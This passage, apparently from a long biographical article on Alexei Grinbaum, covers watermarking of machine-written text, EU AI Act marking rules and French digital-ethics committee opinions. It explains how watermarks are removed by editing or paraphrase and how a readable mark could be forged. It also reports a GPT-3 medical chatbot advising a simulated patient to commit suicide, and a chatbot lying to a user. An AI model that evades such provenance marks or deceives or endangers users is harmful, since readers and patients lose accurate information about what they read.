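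Grinbaum and Adomaitis expect that language models can easily write this way, but they do not report testing the code. They present it as a simple example of a possible mark, and it meets one of their main requirements, that an attentive reader can find it without a secret key.

### Marking the choice of words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, mark the choice of words instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. In the simplest version of their method, the program does the following before each choice:

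1. It turns the previous token into a number and uses that number to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into two equal halves, a whitelist and a blacklist.
3. The model chooses its next token from the whitelist only.

Anyone who knows the procedure can rebuild the lists from the text and count the whitelisted tokens. A human writer, who doesn't know the lists, should choose whitelisted tokens about half the time. If w of the text's T tokens are whitelisted, the test statistic is z = 2(w − T/2)/√T. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as machine-made when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Sixteen tokens, all whitelisted, give z = 4.

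The mark also survives substantial editing. Suppose an opponent who knows the method changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000. Each change can leave two tokens off their whitelists, because each token's whitelist depends on the previous token. At worst, 600 whitelisted tokens remain, and z = 2(600 − 500)/√1000 ≈ 6.3, still well above the threshold. A similar number of evenly spread edits would completely erase the letter code.

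The strict rule can blacklist a word that is almost certain to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule that gives whitelisted tokens a bonus. The bonus can affect the choice when several words would do, but it is too small to displace an obvious one. In a test of this rule on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, the researchers detected 98.4 per cent. Most of the misses were predictable passages, often text the model had memorised.

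Grinbaum and Adomaitis objected to earlier statistical watermarks because only an insider with the key could read them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues partly meet this objection, since a model's owner can publish the detector. Readers would need software to run it, but most would also use software to pick out every 256th letter.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite Grinbaum and Adomaitis once, in their introduction, for the general point that being able to detect machine-made text helps reduce harm. They do not discuss the letter code, and their method does not appear to draw on it.

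### Feelings about digital characters

In *Moral Equivalence in the Metaverse* (2022), Grinbaum and Adomaitis also use Joshua's chatbot as their main case. They ask whether a digital character in a virtual world is morally equivalent to a human being, and distinguish cognitive from emotional equivalence. Cognitive equivalence usually fails because the character and the person remain different in substance. Emotional equivalence holds because a character with a face or a language can cause as much desire or fear as a real person. That is enough for people to attribute moral traits to it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare this process to how oracles work in a story by Plutarch and in a narrative based on Genesis.

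Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote the article as part of TechEthos, the EU project that also funded the watermark paper. They based it on the project's analysis of "digital extended reality", which covers both virtual worlds and conversational programs.

People bring real-world remedies into virtual worlds along with real-world moral problems, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis think this leads to too much policing and a "sanitized metaverse". A rule against insulting people, for instance, protects someone when the target is a person, but not when it is a program. This view is consistent with their wish to have machine text marked, because both positions treat losing track of what is human as a mistake.

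Emotional equivalence can also support an argument for regulation. If a scene in a virtual world frightens a user as much as a real one, that fear may justify a rule to protect the user, even though the character feels nothing and the lack of cognitive equivalence removes its own claim to protection.

Grinbaum continued with the subject in 2023 in a book, *Parole de machines* (roughly, "the speech of machines"), and an article in the journal *Études*. In *Et le nombre s'est fait verbe* ("and the number was made word"), a lecture at the École normale supérieure in Paris, Grinbaum (2025) asked whether people should trust AI systems and whether talking machines change our relation to language and to the human condition. The title reworks the line in John's Gospel about the Word made flesh, and it suits a program that turns calculations into sentences.

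### Whether the machine has to mean nothing

The claim that language models are asemantic has become harder to defend since 2022. In *La Parole aux machines* (2025), Thibaut Giraud, a French writer known on YouTube as "Monsieur Phi", argues that these models build internal representations of what they discuss. In *Robots parleurs*, a 2026 review of the book, Anselin writes that Giraud rejects the popular description of the models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat fragments of text according to probability.

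His best evidence comes from chess. Researchers trained a model on games recorded only as lists of moves. Inside it they found artificial neurons whose activity depended on whether a certain piece stood on a certain square. When they changed the values of those neurons, the model chose moves that made sense if the piece was missing. This shows that the model uses the information, whereas a correlation alone might have been an accident of the training.

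Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran similar experiments on a much larger system. Its researchers found patterns of activity linked to particular subjects and kinds of behaviour. Strengthening one pattern made Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge compulsively, and changing another made it flatter the user.

These results count against the claim that language models do not operate at the level of meaning at all. If a program keeps track of a chessboard, its words are about something, but it does not follow that the program speaks as a person does. Anselin points out that language models rival people if speaking means producing coherent text in conversation, but that the answer is less clear if speaking also requires intention, lived experience and a place in social practices. He cites the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau, who warns of a "metonymical trap" in which people credit the machine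 with an intelligence they read into its output. This is close to what Grinbaum and Adomaitis call projection.

Giraud replies to such doubts with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook and understands none of them. Giraud answers that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole room. The chess experiment cannot show which of them is right, since both could accept everything the researchers measured.

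The argument for marking machine-generated text does not depend on the premise that the program lacks understanding. In an example Grinbaum and Adomaitis use themselves, a teacher who wants to assess a student's critical thinking cannot do so from an essay that someone else wrote, however well the other writer understood the subject. A newspaper's readers need someone who can answer for an article, and representing the facts correctly does not make a program answerable. A campaign that floods a debate with automated messages misrepresents public opinion whether or not the program understands politics.

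Grinbaum and Adomaitis use the golem legend to support a premise about empty words, but even this story makes a better case for marking machines that understand. Jeremiah's golem understands its situation better than its maker does and gives good advice. The problem it describes is that nobody can tell who made whom.

Whether a model means anything by its answers matters when people rely on it for advice. If it means nothing by its medical answers, a patient who trusts them is making a mistake, and a watermark might warn them. But if the model represents illnesses and drugs accurately, the patient may be right to trust it and needs to know how often it is wrong, which a watermark does not show.

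### Marking under the EU AI Act

When Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote, they knew of rules that made companies disclose their use of chatbots, but of none that required a mark in the text itself. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect its origin. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, with exceptions for systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

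The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Under an amendment in the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Content that entered circulation before August does not need a mark, according to the law firm COBALT, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest must carry clear labels.

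Anthropic signed the code in July 2026, one of about 190 signatories. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains its chosen method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words are about equally good, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and", a language model normally picks one using a random number. Claude's watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players use successive digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can later check the moves against its digits.

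Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method makes some words more likely. Anthropic's method changes only the source of the randomness, and the company reports no effect on the quality of the text. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and does not mention the letter code.

Both kinds of watermark work poorly when the model has little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where the model has to write "4". Computer code carries less of the mark than prose for the same reason, although comments in the code can carry some. Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted programs to leave a trace in programming languages as well as human ones, which is harder than they supposed.

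The mark meets their demand not to disturb ordinary readers, but not their demand that an attentive reader be able to find it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says detection is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies. A patient who wonders where a piece of medical advice came from cannot check for the mark directly.

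Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not discuss one reason for the secrecy, which is that anyone who can read a mark can also forge it. Someone who wanted to discredit a journalist could insert "GPT" into a copy of her article at the right intervals and claim that a machine had written it. A secret key makes this harder but leaves readers dependent on whoever holds the key.

Critics also complain that a watermark does not show who did the thinking. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University commentary on Anthropic's decision, calls the policy narrower than its reception as a milestone for transparency suggests. Anthropic says that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a scholar writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas are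 entirely hers. If Claude only proofreads a text lightly, it may choose too few of the words for the mark to be detectable.

The opposite case is worse for teachers. A student can ask Claude for an argument and then write it out in their own words, leaving no mark. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but questions whether the text is then still AI-generated. The teacher, however, wanted to assess the reasoning, which came from Claude. Anthropic also warns that a missing mark doesn't prove a human wrote the text, since the passage may be too short or come from a system that doesn't add a mark.

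## Work on French and European ethics bodies

Grinbaum has belonged to three national bodies for digital ethics in succession. He also chairs a committee at the CEA and serves as an ethics expert to the European Commission. In 2023, he was one of three members who led the drafting of a French committee's opinion (*avis*), a formal, non-binding text of analysis and advice. In it, the committee recommended that the EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, require watermarks in machine-generated text.

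### From CERNA to the CNPEN

The earliest of the three was CERNA, a research ethics commission of Allistene, an alliance of French research organisations in digital science. Sony CSL's biographical note, from around 2019, lists Grinbaum as a member. Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist at the research institute Inria, chaired CERNA from 2018 to 2020, according to CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). He later led both of the committees that followed.

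The CNPEN began with a July 2019 letter in which the Prime Minister asked the president of the CCNE, which covers medicine and the life sciences, for a pilot project on digital ethics. The letter named three subjects: chatbots, autonomous vehicles and AI in medical diagnosis. The committee started in December 2019 under the CCNE's auspices. It had 27 members, including computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers, and its study of chatbots continued work that CERNA had begun, as CNPEN's *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels* (2020) explains.

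The CNPEN could take up a question on its own initiative or at someone else's request. It then formed a working group, sometimes with outside specialists, to write a draft. One or more members, called rapporteurs, led the work on each opinion. By the CNPEN's own account of its procedure, the full committee met every month to debate the drafts. According to CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), the CNPEN produced nine opinions in all, some written jointly with the CCNE, on subjects including facial recognition, health data and virtual worlds.

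### The opinion on chatbots

Grinbaum and Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who studies emotion in spoken human-machine interaction, were co-rapporteurs of CNPEN's opinion *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021). Their working group interviewed a medical professor, a sociologist and staff from a recruitment software company. It also ran a public consultation from June to October 2020, which drew about 100 responses. The committee chose to discuss the answers in three working sessions rather than count them, so the opinion describes disagreements but not how many people took each side. Some respondents thought that insulting a chatbot was no worse than insulting a refrigerator, while others thought it degraded the person doing it.

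The members present adopted the opinion unanimously on 15 September 2021. Like the opinion on autonomous vehicles, it holds that a machine is not a moral agent. Responsibility falls on the user, the developer, the people who select the training data and the manufacturer, in shares that depend on the case. The opinion contains thirteen recommendations, ten design principles and eleven research questions. The main recommendations are these:

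- Manufacturers must limit how much a chatbot resembles a person, and anyone who talks to one must learn that it is a machine.
- If a chatbot can influence behaviour by design, the manufacturer must get the user's consent, which the user can withdraw at any time.
- A chatbot should not answer insults with insults or report them to an authority.
- Medical chatbots must not encourage excessive trust or let patients mistake them for a qualified doctor.
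- Public authorities must regulate chatbots in toys according to their effects on children's development.
- Parliament should regulate "deadbots", which imitate people who have died, but only after a wide public debate.

The committee asked for both disclosure and limits on personification, because disclosure does not stop people from becoming emotionally involved. It discussed the case of Joshua's chatbot a year before Grinbaum and Adomaitis did.

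The rule against reporting insults also resembles Grinbaum's earlier objection to machines that act as informers. The consultation questionnaire included a question about a chatbot that might "behave like an informer by calling the police". But the committee adopted the opinion as a whole and did not say who contributed which idea.

Ordinary data protection does not solve the problem of consent for deadbots, because a dead person cannot withdraw permission to use their messages. Without a special law, only the user can decide when to stop. The committee wants rules on the dead person's consent, the reuse of their data, the program's name and vocabulary, and how long it may run, though it does not propose a time limit itself. It describes a Japanese robot that wore a printed mask of the dead person's face and was designed to work for 49 days, the traditional period of mourning.

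The opinion leaves many other difficult choices open. For example, a chatbot that refuses to order fast food for a user who has not exercised enough could lie that the restaurant has run out, or it could explain the medical reasons at length. The committee considers manipulation morally problematic even when it is useful, but it does not say which response developers should program. It asks them to balance the interests of users in general with those of the person in the conversation.

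CNPEN addressed the recommendations to public authorities, industry, researchers and users in *Agents conversationnels* (2021), its press release of 9 November. Grinbaum presented them at a meeting on digital ethics in Toulouse on 20 June 2022. The schedule, *Program* (2022), lists him for a ten-minute presentation and a round table about ethics in different sectors.

He also discussed the opinion with the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Its article *Chatbots en santé* reports that the company Nabla built a medical chatbot on GPT-3 in 2020, against OpenAI's advice, and that in tests the chatbot advised a simulated patient to commit suicide. Grinbaum told the newspaper that the health chatbots then in use were deterministic because they followed decision trees, but that the sector still needed a "human guarantee". OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year after the opinion came out,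 and millions of people could then ask medical questions to a program that did not follow a decision tree.

### The opinion on generative AI

Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, asked the CNPEN for advice on generative AI on 20 February 2023. The committee adopted its opinion, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative*, on 30 June. The rapporteurs were Grinbaum, Devillers and Raja Chatila, a professor of robotics and AI at Sorbonne University. They heard from Google, the AI company Hugging Face, the French supercomputing agency and several government officials. Their list of hearings includes no organisation of teachers or users, although one section of the opinion deals with education.

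The opinion contains ten recommendations on design and research and twelve on governance. The committee asks the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, to watermark the output, and asks regulators to make this compulsory. The watermark must be robust, meaning hard to remove, and interoperable, meaning that one program can check text from any company's model. The committee admits that these aims are hard to reconcile, since every company would have to follow a common approach, and calls for more research.

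CNPEN cites Grinbaum and Adomaitis's paper on watermarks, along with work by Aaronson and by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It agrees with Grinbaum and Adomaitis that language models are "asemantic" and gives the same reason for wanting a mark. Because Grinbaum was a rapporteur, this agreement is not independent support for the paper, although the full committee did accept the argument. The committee changed the paper's proposal by leaving detection to software instead of an attentive reader.

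The committee recommends that, before releasing a model, companies look for unexpected behaviour, if necessary with an independent team that tries to make the model fail, and publish the results along with the model. Before release, they should also study how a dominant language affects output in other languages. The committee gives the example of BLOOM, a multilingual model whose training data was 30 per cent English and 12.9 per cent French. The committee also recommends that schools not introduce generative AI until researchers have studied its effects on teaching and on pupils' cognitive development.

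Two of the recommendations are in tension. One is that designers should avoid "overpolicing" and not alter a model's language more than necessary, a concern that Grinbaum and Adomaitis had raised about virtual worlds. Another is that filters should make users less likely to attribute human qualities to the program. A company could follow both only if it knew how much filtering was necessary. Under the opinion, restrictions should be proportionate to proven risks, which is little help with a new product whose risks nobody has measured.

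The EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and the committee also wanted it to treat generative AI systems and any foundation model placed on the market as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. Publishing a model openly under a non-commercial licence would not count as placing it on the market, but its designers would still have to evaluate it and be transparent about it.

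### The permanent committee

A decree of 23 May 2024 created the CCNEN to replace the pilot committee. It has a president and twenty members, with equal numbers of women and men. Terms last three years and can be renewed once. The CCNEN can choose its own subjects or accept requests from the President of the Republic, ministers, universities and certain foundations. CCNE (2024) announced that it would give the CCNEN administrative and technical support and that the two committees would write joint opinions on shared subjects.

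Emmanuel Macron appointed Kirchner president of the CCNEN in February 2025, but the committee did not have its full membership until the autumn. *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique*, in the Journal officiel de la République française (2025), appoints Grinbaum on the proposal of the minister for digital affairs. Other ministers proposed six more members, and bodies such as the Academy of Sciences, the data protection authority and the national research centre CNRS proposed most of the rest.

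Members are unpaid and act independently of the institutions that propose them, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). Grinbaum therefore does not represent the minister. Six of the new committee's twenty members, including Grinbaum and Chatila, had served on its predecessor, the CNPEN, as had Kirchner.

Biographies that describe Grinbaum as a current member of CNPEN are out of date. The mistake may persist because CNPEN's list of members, which includes him, is still online.

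### Neurotechnologies

The CCNEN published its first opinion on 7 April 2026, jointly with the CCNE. It is nevertheless number 10, because the committee continued the CNPEN's numbering. CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026) deals with devices that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system, including interfaces that let a person control a machine through brain activity. The two committees think that devices available now or in the near future probably cannot "read thoughts" in the ordinary sense. They still want the law to treat all neural data as sensitive personal data, and they propose four bans:

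- invasive devices, such as brain implants, without a validated medical purpose;
- the use of neural data for targeted advertising or to feed any recommendation algorithm;
- systems that turn brain activity into bets, purchases or other decisions with financial consequences for the user;
- the use of digital neurotechnologies by children and adolescents outside research and medicine.

The committees also ask for procedures to help patients continue treatment if the company their implant depends on closes. They consider it discrimination for employers to use neural data to hire, promote or dismiss people. The opinion is much stricter than the 2021 one, which did not recommend banning any kind of chatbot. The committees justify the difference on the grounds that these devices have direct access to the brain and that their benefits outside medicine are very uncertain.

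Work on the opinion began under the CNPEN. The rapporteurs were Jean-Antoine Girault, a neurologist, and Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the aerospace laboratory ONERA. In *Neurotechnologies*, Girault (2025) reported that 20 hearings had been held by October 2025. Grinbaum was a member of the CCNEN when it adopted the text on 12 February 2026, but this does not establish that he helped write it or was present for the vote.

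### The CEA committee and European work

Grinbaum also chairs the CEA's pilot operational committee on digital ethics (Comité opérationnel pilote d'éthique du numérique). Futuribles' *GRINBAUM Alexei* and the CCNEN's announcement both mention this role, but neither gives the committee's remit, start date or any publications. The word "operational" suggests that it deals with the CEA's own research and does not advise the country as a whole. Inria has an operational committee that assesses the legal and ethical risks of research, which Kirchner chaired from 2012 to 2018. If the CEA's committee works the same way, most of its advice would go to individual research teams, and outsiders would have little chance to judge it.

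A conference programme from the Observatoire de l'Intelligence Artificielle de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026) identifies Grinbaum as the committee's chair and lists his keynote on the ethics of designing companion chatbots. The CNPEN had already discussed a Japanese "virtual girlfriend" and the risk of emotional dependence in 2021.

His slides for another talk, *L'IA generative et la science*, also describe him as an expert of the European Commission. The Commission uses outside experts to check research proposals for ethical problems before it funds them. CCNE's biography of him confirms that he serves as an ethics expert but does not list the proposals or programmes he has worked on.

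The same biography credits him with contributions to three recent EU projects, in addition to observatoryNano and RRI-Practice. TechEthos studied the ethics of new technologies with large social and economic effects, and his work on it includes the papers on watermarks and virtual worlds that he wrote with Adomaitis. iRECS dealt with training in research ethics, and MultiRATE with ways to assess how ready a technology is for use. The biography names him only as a contributor to these two, without attributing particular results to him.

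### What the opinions have changed

Companies and ministries do not have to follow French ethics opinions, and it is hard to prove that one has changed a law. The CNPEN's recommendation on watermarks may have influenced the AI Act, which now requires such marks. The committee wrote its opinion partly to contribute to the debate on the Act, and adopted it before the final negotiations. But other people were making the same case, and no document shows that the negotiators acted on the committee's advice.

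The 2021 recommendation that people must know when they are talking to a machine is even weaker evidence of influence. The European Commission had proposed such a duty that April, five months before the committee adopted its opinion, and a Californian law had required some chatbots to disclose what they were since 2019. The committee discussed both texts.

The EU did not adopt one of the CNPEN's most far-reaching recommendations, that all generative systems and foundation models be classed as high-risk. The AI Act instead sets separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. A system built on such a model is high-risk only if its use falls into a listed category.

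Another ethics committee has made clearer use of this work. The Comité d'éthique du CNRS (2024) drew on texts by the CNPEN and CERNA in an opinion on robots and chatbots, and said that these texts shed useful light on the issues. This shows that specialists read the opinions, but they belong to a small circle. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a member of the CNPEN, had earlier chaired the CNRS committee.

The effect of the neurotechnology opinion should be easier to trace, because the opinion proposes exact wording for the Penal Code. Article 225-3 refers to data from "brain imaging techniques", and the two committees want to add "and other techniques for measuring brain activity". They have also asked to have the subject on the agenda when France next revises its bioethics law.
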